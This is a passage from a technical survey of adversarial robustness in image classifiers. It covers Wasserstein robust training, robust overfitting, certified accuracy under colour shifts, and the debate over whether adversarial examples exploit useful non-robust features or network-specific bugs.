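Better allocation of the budget explains most of the drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, keeping the 2023 attack's method of finding error points and changing only how the budget is allocated lowered accuracy to 31.42%. The full new attack lowers accuracy on this network by 21.5 points more than the 2023 attack, over twice the largest gain from Bai and colleagues' training. Until someone runs the new attack on their fine-tuned networks, we can't say how much of that gain is real.

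Some of the new errors may not be real errors, because the search can move an image by up to four times the radius, or 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even attacks limited to 8/255 left some images unrecognisable.

### When cross-entropy prefers the worse classifier

Most methods in this area train on cross-entropy, although developers want few errors. Le and colleagues asked when the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their worst-case error. They prove that this holds for every dataset, budget and pair of classifiers only if the loss takes one value for all right answers and a higher one for all wrong answers, up to a constant for each label. Cross-entropy fails this condition because it also depends on confidence.

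Suppose there are ten labels, every image in the data has the same one, and two classifiers ignore the image entirely. One gives the correct label a probability of 0.11 and splits the rest evenly, so it is always right, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.21. The other gives the correct label 0.49 and a single wrong label 0.51, so it is always wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. Changing the pixels affects neither loss, so the classifier that is always wrong has the lower loss at every attack budget. Le and colleagues prove that reversals almost this extreme exist at every radius and order, including order infinity, so ordinary adversarial training has the same problem.

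The mismatch is less extreme in real networks, but it may still occur. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the normal test set and found at least one pair in which the network with higher robust accuracy also had higher worst-case cross-entropy. They estimated both quantities using attacks, so the ranking by exact values might differ. Sinha and colleagues' certificate remains a valid upper bound on error, but a developer who uses it to choose between two networks may pick the worse one.

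### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting, and it usually begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that training against a whole neighbourhood of distributions does not prevent it.

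They blame sampling error. A finite training set may contain too few hard cases, and moving images does not correct their frequency. They therefore let the attacker first move images within a Wasserstein budget and then reweight them within a KL budget. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images and then gives more weight to those with the highest loss. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured under ten-step PGD with a separate budget of 8/255 for each image.

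| Training | Unaltered | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.80 | 52.91 | 45.16 | 7.75 |
| Wasserstein | 83.87 | 53.23 | 46.60 | 6.63 |
| Wasserstein with reweighting | 83.34 | 51.95 | 48.58 | 3.36 |

Reweighting cuts the drop that Wasserstein training suffers after its best epoch by almost half, and it gives the best network at the end of training. But developers can keep the network from the best epoch instead, and there PGD training beats the reweighted version by one point, or by 1.8 points on a larger network. Plain Wasserstein training leads PGD training by 0.3 points at the best epoch, which is within the variation between runs. Against attacks on single images, Wasserstein training has therefore added almost nothing to ordinary adversarial training with early stopping.

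Liu and colleagues also prove that their training loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the adversarial loss in the population. The bound is informative only if the KL budget exceeds a quantity proportional to the number of small balls needed to cover the data, divided by the number of training images. They argue that this is practical because CIFAR-10 images vary along only about 26 dimensions. But at the resolution their theorem requires for a budget of 8/255, covering even a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 takes roughly 10³⁹ balls, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The theorem may explain why reweighting helps, but it can't certify a network of this kind.

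### The cost in ordinary risk

All five networks in the fine-tuning experiment lost accuracy on unaltered images. More data or better optimisation might avoid such a loss, so Mehrabi and colleagues studied simple models with unlimited data and computing power. Any trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images that remains under those conditions must come from the problem itself.

For linear regression with squared error and an order-2 budget of ε, they prove that

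distributional risk = ( √(ordinary risk) + ε‖θ‖ )²

An attacker who moves an input by some distance changes the prediction by at most ‖θ‖ times that distance, so the root mean square error can rise by at most ε‖θ‖. Smaller weights limit this increase but fit the data less well. Suppose the true slope is 1, the input and the noise both have variance 1, and ε is 0.5. A slope of 1 has an ordinary risk of 1 and a distributional risk of 2.25. Distributional risk is lowest at a slope of about 0.42, where it falls to 1.87 but ordinary risk rises to 1.33.

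The two risks don't always conflict. When the data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and the classifier is linear, the same classifier minimises both risks if the attacker's distance is ℓ2 and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances. Mehrabi and colleagues mention only the ℓ2 condition in their introduction, but their proof also uses the condition on the variances. With ℓ∞ distances, the risks conflict again. The conflict also persisted in two-layer networks with random first-layer weights. Widening these networks from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both risks but didn't close the gap between their best values. The two-layer result relies on an approximation for small budgets.

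### Accuracy certificates for known transformations

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certify accuracy directly, for any network, including those with ReLUs. Their model alters each image at random before classifying it. If Q lies within an order-1 Wasserstein distance ε of P, with labels fixed, then

| accuracy on P − accuracy on Q | ≤ ψ(ε)

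The function ψ depends only on the random alteration. It limits how different the randomised versions of two images can be, measured by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The proof is short:

1. Take two images at distance d. The network sees only their randomised versions, so its chances of answering correctly differ by at most ψ(d).
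2. Pair the images of P with those of Q by the cheapest transport plan. The two accuracies differ by at most the average of ψ(d) over the pairs.
3. Choose ψ so that it never decreases and its graph never bends upwards. The average of ψ(d) is then at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue values by separate powers of 2 and rescale the image so that its highest value is 1. The distance between two images is the ℓ2 norm of the three exponents that turn one into the other. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the exponents, ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. A model with 90% accuracy on P is guaranteed at least 70% accuracy at a distance of σ/2, 52% at σ and 22% at 2σ, but has no guarantee by 4σ. More noise slows the decline but makes the original task harder.

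For brightness and saturation, the noise is uniform with width a, and the guarantee falls linearly to zero at distance a. For hue, the guarantee is the same at every distance, because hue is an angle and rotating it by a random amount around the full circle gives the same distribution whatever the starting hue. Keeping one colour channel at random and rescaling it has the same effect for colour shifts, since rescaling cancels any multiplication of that channel. The resulting model has a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 at every distance. A standard confidence bound accounts for the finite number of test images, so these certificates hold for the population with 99.9% confidence.

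The same theorem covers pixel attacks with a shared ℓ2 budget if the noise is added to the pixels. The certified accuracy was well above an undefended network's accuracy under a real attack that targeted the easiest images first, though Kumar and colleagues did not compare it with an adversarially trained network. The bound holds in both directions, so it also applies to data subtly altered to make it useless for training. A randomised model that does well on held-out altered images must do nearly as well on clean ones, if the alterations were small and made separately for each image.

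Adversarial training in a pixel ball doesn't offer this protection against colour shifts, since a strong tint is a huge change in pixels. The protection comes from choosing a distance that fits the shift and randomly altering the input, without searching for a worst case. The transformation must also have a formula in which two changes in a row equal one change with the parameters added. Any image that the formula can't produce is infinitely far from the original, and Kumar and colleagues leave changes such as weather to future work.

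## Non-robust features: predictive patterns that small changes reverse

The training methods described so far defend a network without explaining why it is vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the cause is in the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label well, even on new images, but a tiny change to an image can reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns because they help it predict the label, and an attacker fools it by reversing them.

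If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network that adversarial examples can fool has learned something true about the data, and generalizing better may not make it harder to fool. Earlier explanations mostly treated adversarial examples as defects, caused by overfitting to a finite training set or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If overfitting were the only cause, a network that generalized better would be harder to fool.

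### Useful features and robust features

"Feature" here has its data sense: any function f that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and suppose f has been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The average of y · f(x) is then the correlation between the feature and the label. Ilyas and colleagues give three definitions:

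- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.
- It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x.
- It is a useful non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

An attacker can therefore make a useful non-robust feature point, on average, to the wrong label.

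For example, suppose the data have two independent features. Given the label y, feature A has mean y and standard deviation 1, and feature B has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. A classifier that uses one feature predicts the label from that feature's sign. The attacker can shift each feature by 0.2 against the label.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 84.1% | 97.7% |
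| Accuracy after the shift | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Correlation after the shift | 0.57 | −0.89 |

B is the better predictor because, within each class, its mean is two standard deviations from zero, while A's is one. But the shift reverses the sign of B's mean, from 0.1y to −0.1y, and only reduces A's from y to 0.8y. Each correlation is the feature's mean for y = 1 divided by its standard deviation over both classes combined, which is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 for A and √(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11 for B.

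The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of A + 40B. It is right 98.7% of the time, but only 7.6% after the shift. Ordinary training favours this classifier because using any useful feature lowers the loss, whether or not the feature is robust. Under attack, no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores B, which is right 78.8% of the time.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation set. If the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.05, B keeps a correlation of 0.45 and counts as robust. It becomes non-robust once the limit exceeds 0.1, as A does once the limit exceeds 1. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for any linear feature aᵀx on centred data:

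robust usefulness = correlation with the label − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

Here ‖a‖\* is the most that aᵀx can change when x moves by one unit in the attacker's norm, and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of aᵀx over the data. For B with ε = 0.2, this gives 0.89 − 0.2/0.11, or about −0.89. A feature's robustness depends on the kind of perturbation as well as its size. For example, the horizontal position of a bright bar is robust to small changes in pixel values but not to shifting the whole image sideways.

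Goh also found a weakness in the definition. Goh's example is the sum of feature A and ten times a useless feature that has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The sum has a correlation of about 0.71 with the label, but a shift of 0.2 in both features changes the correlation to about −0.85. The definition therefore classes the sum as a useful non-robust feature, although everything useful in it comes from A, which is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point but argue that their experiments rule out this kind of feature as the explanation of their results.

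The definitions also concern averages, so a useful feature can mislead on particular images. On 4–5% of ImageNet validation images, an ordinary network is wrong and an adversarially trained one is right. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of these errors to misleading non-robust cues.

### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. On CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

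1. Train a network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be the activations of its last layer before the output.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
3. Change the pixels of this second image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to g(x).
4. Add the result to a new training set with the label y.

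Each activation is a function of the image, so it is also a feature in the data sense. Step 3 copies the features that the robust network uses, and is assumed not to change any others. Those other features should therefore keep the values they had in the randomly chosen image, which is unrelated to the label y, so they can't help to predict y.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this "robustified" dataset in the ordinary way and tested it on normal test images. They also made a version of the dataset by starting from random noise in step 2, and a control dataset by using an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

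| Training | Unaltered | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, robustified images made from noise | 84.1 | 48.3 | 29.4 |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a network that withstood many attacks, although it was trained on no adversarial examples. In the control, the same steps with an ordinary network as the filter produced almost no robustness, so the procedure alone doesn't create it. The pattern also held for networks whose architecture differed from the filter's, so the images were not simply passing on the filter's weights.

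The experiment rules out any explanation in which part of ordinary training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) draw this conclusion in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but add that they don't regard the dataset as the only cause of vulnerability.

Training on the robustified images still produced much less robustness than adversarial training. The network trained on the images made from noise had a robust accuracy of 77.3% on its own training images at ε = 0.25. This fell to 62.5% on new images made the same way and to 48.3% on normal test images. Part of the gap is therefore a failure to generalize, and part is a distribution shift between the filtered images and normal ones. The filtering may also be incomplete, since *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues,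 2026) found non-robust features remaining in such data.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The filtering experiment shows what happens when non-robust features are mostly missing. To find out whether they are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which nothing else points to the correct label:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image x, choose a target class t.
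3. Attack the network with PGD, within a small ℓ2 ball around x, until it classifies the altered image as t.
4. Add the altered image to a new training set with the label t.

The budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels, for example a normal-looking picture of a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal images with their correct labels. They chose each target at random in one version, and in the other they gave every class a fixed target, the next class on the list.

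| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that learned only what people see in these pictures would do no better than that when the targets are random, and worse when they are fixed. The tiny perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the label in normal images.

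The restricted ImageNet figures need careful interpretation because 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes are dog breeds. Always answering "dog" would be right about 58% of the time, not far below the reported 64.4%. But the training labels did not favor that answer. With fixed targets, every picture of a dog was labeled as another class, and with random targets, all nine labels were about equally common.

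Choosing targets at random does not fully prevent robust features from contributing to the result. In the two-feature example, if the attacker shifts each feature by 0.2 towards a random target, B has a correlation of 0.87 with the new label, but A also has one of 0.14. Goh (2019) confirms in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features do contribute a little.

Fixed targets close the loophole by making robust features misleading. With two classes, the fixed target is always the opposite label. After a shift of 0.2 towards it, A still correlates with the old label, so its correlation with the new one is −0.57, while B's is 0.89. The best linear classifier for this relabelled data gives A a small negative weight and B a large positive one. Although it learned only from wrong labels, it classifies 93.1% of normal data correctly.

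Goh's artificial feature can't account for the results, for the same reason. An attack on it would reverse only the useless part. A new classifier would learn to rely on that part and on the useful part in the wrong direction, so it would do no better than guessing on normal data. But in the experiment, networks trained with fixed targets did far better than guessing.

As a further check, Ilyas and colleagues also built the fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network. A network trained on this version classified only 5.8% of normal test images correctly. It gave the next class on the list for 65.5% of them, so it had learned to associate the visible content with the shifted labels. A network trained on the version built with an ordinary network classified 43.7% correctly and gave the next class for 16.2%. This second network relied more on the perturbations than on anything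 a person would notice, although both were available in training.

On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, the networks' accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones, so they had not merely adapted to quirks of a much-used test set. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) also found the effect in all five medical datasets they tried.

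These results count against the view that adversarial examples exploit only accidents of one network's training. In their reply to commentators, Engstrom and colleagues imagine a network that puts a large weight on a feature that means nothing in normal images. An attacker could fool that network by changing the feature slightly, but a second network trained on the attacked images would learn the same feature and fail on normal test images. The experiment does not show that every adversarial example uses predictive features, and Ilyas and colleagues say that some may not.

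### Why one attack fools many networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others with different architectures or different training images, which is known as transfer. If the weakness comes from patterns in the data, we should expect transfer, because separately trained networks tend to learn many of the same patterns. Accidents of training could explain transfer only if the same accidents recurred in each network.

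Ilyas and colleagues tested a more specific prediction. Some architectures may be better than others at learning the non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses. These architectures should learn more from the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, and when trained on normal data they should also be easier to fool with attacks made for it. The researchers measured both for five architectures:

1. They trained each architecture on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on normal test images.
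2. They trained each architecture on the original data, and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it.

Architectures with higher accuracy in the first test were fooled more often in the second. The relationship also appeared when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

Five architectures is a small sample, and architectures that resemble a ResNet-50 in some other way might score high on both tests. Perturbations designed not to transfer give the trend some support. Networks trained on images altered in this way did not learn to classify normal images, which Engstrom and colleagues report is consistent with the trend.

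### The data's distance and the attacker's

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which they can calculate the effect of an attack exactly. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training data most probable. It labels a new point x with the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The two-feature example fits this model, and the rule gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 40.

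The learned covariance Σ defines the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) for a change δ, which measures the change in standard deviations. A shift of 0.2 has Mahalanobis size 0.2 along A and 4 along B, while its size in the attacker's ℓ2 norm is 0.2 in both directions. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a change is small in the ℓ2 norm but large in Mahalanobis distance.

The first theorem shows how this mismatch raises the loss. The attacker may move points any distance but pays a price that grows with the squared distance, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues. Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the loss by

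Σᵢ [ ( C·sᵢ / (C·sᵢ − 1) )² − 1 ]

where sᵢ is the variance in direction i and C sets the price. C must be greater than 1/sᵢ for every direction, or the attacker would move points without limit. In the example the variances are 1 and 0.0025. With C = 500, direction A adds 0.004 to the sum and direction B adds 24. If the same total variance were divided equally between the two directions, the sum would be only 0.016. For a fixed total variance, the increase is always smallest when all directions have the same variance, because the data's distance is then proportional to the attacker's.

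The theorem is less closely connected to classification than it may seem. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood (how improbable a point is for its own class), not the error rate. The formula doesn't contain μ, so a direction with little variance adds just as much whether or not it is related to the label. Goh's formula for linear features is closer to the definitions because it includes both the correlation with the label and the ratio between the two measures of distance.

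The second theorem describes what adversarial training learns in this model. For small budgets, the estimated centre μ stays the same, but the covariance becomes

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ rises with the attacker's budget. At a budget of zero, Σ_r equals Σ. As the budget grows, Σ_r comes to resemble a multiple of the identity, so the learned distance becomes a blend of the data's and the attacker's. The proof lets the attacker share a budget across points, as in a Wasserstein ball of order 2, but in high dimensions this is nearly the same as a fixed budget for each point.

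In the two-feature example, adversarial training with a budget of about 0.05 gives 1/λ = 0.005. This makes the classifier treat B as noisier than it is in the data. The estimated standard deviation of B doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, while that of A hardly changes, and the weight on B relative to A falls from 40 to about 10. Accuracy on unaltered data falls from 98.7% to 96.4%, but accuracy after a shift of 0.2 rises from 7.6% to 42.6%.

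The gradient of the classifier's score is the direction in which the score changes fastest. A third theorem shows that, in the worst case over possible centres, adversarial training brings the gradient closer to the line between the two centres. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line falls from about 83 to 79 degrees. This may help explain why the gradients of robust image classifiers look more like recognisable objects.

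Robustness lowers accuracy in this example, but not in every case. Ilyas and colleagues describe another distribution in which ordinary training finds a perfectly accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) give the data, the attack and the defence separate geometries. If an attack mainly uses directions unrelated to the label, strong enough adversarial training neutralises it without lowering accuracy, but defending directions that help to predict the label does lower accuracy. They also prove that with plenty of data and only one kind of feature, adversarial training makes almost no difference, because the classifier has no other, more robust feature to use.

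### Vulnerability as a mismatch with people

On this account, a robust feature such as a dog's ears and a non-robust one such as an invisible texture both predict "dog", and nothing in the data makes the texture wrong. It counts as a weakness because people consider two images the same when they differ only in that texture, and they choose the perturbation set accordingly. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. Eliminating overfitting would not remove adversarial examples as long as useful non-robust features remain and training rewards their use.

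Some methods for explaining a network's decisions smooth or restrict their output until it makes sense to people. If the network relies on non-robust features that people can't see, such an explanation leaves out part of the basis for the decision. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be both understandable and faithful only if training has made the network use features that people understand.

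Adversarial training is one way to do this. It imposes a prior, which is an assumption that a learner brings to the data. Here the assumption is that changes inside the perturbation set don't matter. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) propose choosing changes that people withstand, to encourage the network to use features more like the ones people use.

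One test of this idea was to alter a photograph until it produced the same activations in the network's last layer before the output as an unrelated photograph. With an ordinary network, the altered picture could still look like the original. With an adversarially trained network, the activations came close only after the picture had changed far more than the limit used in training, and by then it resembled the second photograph. Training against small changes had therefore also affected how the network responded to very large ones.

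The usefulness of this prior depends on the perturbation set. The watery background in the Waterbirds dataset is spurious, but small pixel changes can't replace it, so it may well count as a robust feature inside a small epsilon-ball. Adversarial training in that ball would then add no penalty for relying on it.

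## Are non-robust features real, and do they explain every attack?

The account given by Ilyas and colleagues makes three claims:

- Existence: useful non-robust features exist.
- Reliance: networks trained in the ordinary way use them.
- Explanation: adversarial examples work by reversing them.

Each of these claims could be true even if the next is false. A pattern might predict the label without any network using it, and even if a network does use it, an attacker might fool that network in some other way. In their introduction, Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalize well, but they allow for other causes in a footnote. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several responses, most with new experiments, alongside replies from the original team.

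### Faint traces of robust features

The best evidence for existence is the relabelled-data experiment, but with random targets, faint traces of robust features also contributed to its result. Goh measured this leakage on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a linear classifier to be robust. It computes ten weighted sums of the pixel values, one for each class.
2. Check that the sums are robust to changes of ℓ2 size 0.25. Such a change can move a weighted sum by at most 0.25 times the ℓ2 norm of its weights, so the check is exact.
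3. Train a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, giving it only these ten sums.
4. Test it on normal images with their correct labels.

The new classifier scored 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with fixed ones, where guessing gives 10%. The network trained on random targets reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, so the ten sums account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above guessing, or about a quarter. Goh instead compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the figure for restricted ImageNet.

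This is a lower bound, because more complex robust features could leak more. Ilyas and colleagues obtained a similar figure with a different method. They built the random-target images by attacking an adversarially trained network, which should alter mainly robust features. A new network trained on these images had 25.2% accuracy at the end of training, though its accuracy had been higher earlier.

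Goh found no leakage with fixed targets, and the full network still reached 43.7% accuracy. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues call the concern valid and say it was one of their reasons for building the fixed-target version. The claim that non-robust features exist should therefore be based on that version.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature gives the claim much less support. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) calls it vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features by this definition. For any robust feature, we can define a second feature that has the same value on every image the distribution can produce and the opposite value on all other images. The two are equally useful, but a tiny change that moves an image outside the distribution reverses the second. A network need not compute such a function, so the existence claim is interesting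 only if it concerns features that networks can learn.

Another commentator, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network might just be learning to imitate the first. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this fits their account, because copying the first network's features would help on normal images only if those features predict the correct labels.

If networks learn such features, an attacker can use them to sabotage training data. Nakkiran points out that the fixed-target result doesn't depend on how the classes are numbered. Suppose an attacker nudges every training image towards the next class but keeps its correct label. The network should then learn to label normal images as the previous class. Nakkiran infers from the CIFAR-10 figures that it would do so 43.7% of the time, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer, even though every training image would look correctly labelled.

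### Attacks with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran's main target is the explanation claim. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and this gradient may combine useful patterns with quirks of one network. To turn a dog into a plane, for example, the attack might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran designed an attack that avoids such patterns:

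1. Train the network to be attacked, f, and ten others of the same design from different random starting weights.
2. Within the epsilon-ball, search for the altered image x′ that minimises L(f, x′, t) plus the average of L(fᵢ, x′, y) over the ten other networks. Here t is the target class and y the correct label.
3. Test x′ on a freshly trained network that played no part in step 2.

Making the dog bluer would raise the second term, because the other networks presumably also associate blue with planes. The attack has to find a change that affects f but not the other networks.

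The table compares this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10, with all results in per cent. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, and the ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times the usual size. For the last two columns, Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment and scored the resulting network against the correct labels and against the labels shifted by one class.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
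|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's attack fools f almost every time, but a network trained on the resulting images learns only what people see in them. These adversarial examples are "bugs", meaning faults of one trained network that don't correspond to anything useful in the data.

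Crawford and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with random targets, so that the visible content no longer predicted the training labels. The new network scored 11.3%, barely better than guessing, compared with 62.0% for images made with PGD. This answers the objection that a useful pattern was present in the earlier test and the network ignored it because the visible content was easier to learn.

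Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs exist and say they never meant to deny it. They argue that fixing every bug would still leave the attacks that use predictive features. This is a good answer, but it defends a weaker claim than the one in the paper's introduction.

They also argue that a network given both kinds of pattern can prefer the non-robust ones, as theirs did. Nakkiran's results show that networks don't always do this. With ℓ∞ PGD, the new network did better on the shifted labels, so it relied more on the visible content.

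Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), plus random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, it had to give different answers to nearly identical images, which requires a function that changes steeply.

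This vulnerability comes from overfitting, the older explanation that Ilyas and colleagues had argued was incomplete. It required both the pixel noise and the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues take this as further evidence that the dataset matters, because ordinary training on the same images with correct labels gives a robust network.

### How common the two kinds are

A constructed attack shows that bugs are possible, but not how often ordinary attacks use them. Crawford and colleagues estimate this by checking whether an adversarial example also affects sister networks:

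1. Train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, from different random starting weights, and average their predicted probabilities.
2. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the averaged predictions for the original image and for the altered one. This distance is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge.
3. Divide by the average distance between normal images from the two classes involved.

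A score near 1 means the sister networks respond to the alteration as they would to a normal image of the other class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, which suggests a bug. The table gives the percentage of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1 at each ℓ∞ budget tested.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 | – | – |
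| Sharpness-aware | 27.8 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8 | 36.6 | 24.5 | 3.5 |

Against an ordinary network, most successful attacks were bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none were bugs at the standard budget of 8/255. Against an adversarially trained network, more than a third of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs. Non-robust features therefore explain standard attacks on ordinary networks well, but they don't explain many of the attacks that succeed against adversarially trained ones.

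These figures describe only the adversarial examples that PGD finds. Nakkiran's attack found bugs for nearly every image at 8/255, where PGD found almost none. The measure also assumes that networks trained from different starting points share the data's features and nothing else. If an architecture produces the same fault every time, the measure counts that fault as a feature, and if only one network learns a useful pattern, it counts the pattern as a bug. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum.

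Further evidence suggests that the distinction is real. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training to adversarial examples. Examples made with PGD kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. Bugs seem to occupy regions of input space so small that almost any disturbance moves an example out of them.

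The second result comes from sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at every budget below 8/255, but it didn't make the features more robust. The smallest ℓ∞ change that altered features shared with the sister networks averaged 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. This is good evidence that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses.

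### Patterns that other kinds of training miss

The relabelled-data experiment tests usefulness only in supervised learning, where a network learns from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that this test is too easy. If someone stamps a meaningless symbol on every training picture of a dog, the symbol predicts "dog" perfectly even though it has nothing to do with dogs. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training.

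They compared supervised learning with three self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of one image and different activations to different images. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. The experiment had four steps:

1. Make a robust and a non-robust version of the training images with the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues. The non-robust version uses an ordinary network as the filter.
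2. Train a network on each version with each of the four methods.
3. Freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its activations, using the labels of the same version.
4. Measure accuracy on normal test images, and divide it by the accuracy that the same method reaches when trained on the original images.

The final score is the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although the non-robust version reached 0.645 under supervised learning.

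The patterns may still predict labels well despite these low scores. In the non-robust images, everything visible comes from a randomly chosen picture, and the pattern that matches the label is a change of at most 0.5 in ℓ2. A network trained to fill in missing patches can ignore such a faint change with little increase in its error. Contrastive learning trains a network to ignore whatever its random crops and colour changes disturb. Either method may therefore discard a pattern that predicts the label. The final score is the minimum across methods, so adding another method that ignores fine detail can lower it but never raise it.

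The patterns were also somewhat useful to the other methods. Under contrastive learning, the CIFAR-10 ratio was 0.433. Li and colleagues report that a contrastive network is 78.5% accurate on normal images, so this ratio corresponds to roughly 34% accuracy, more than three times chance.

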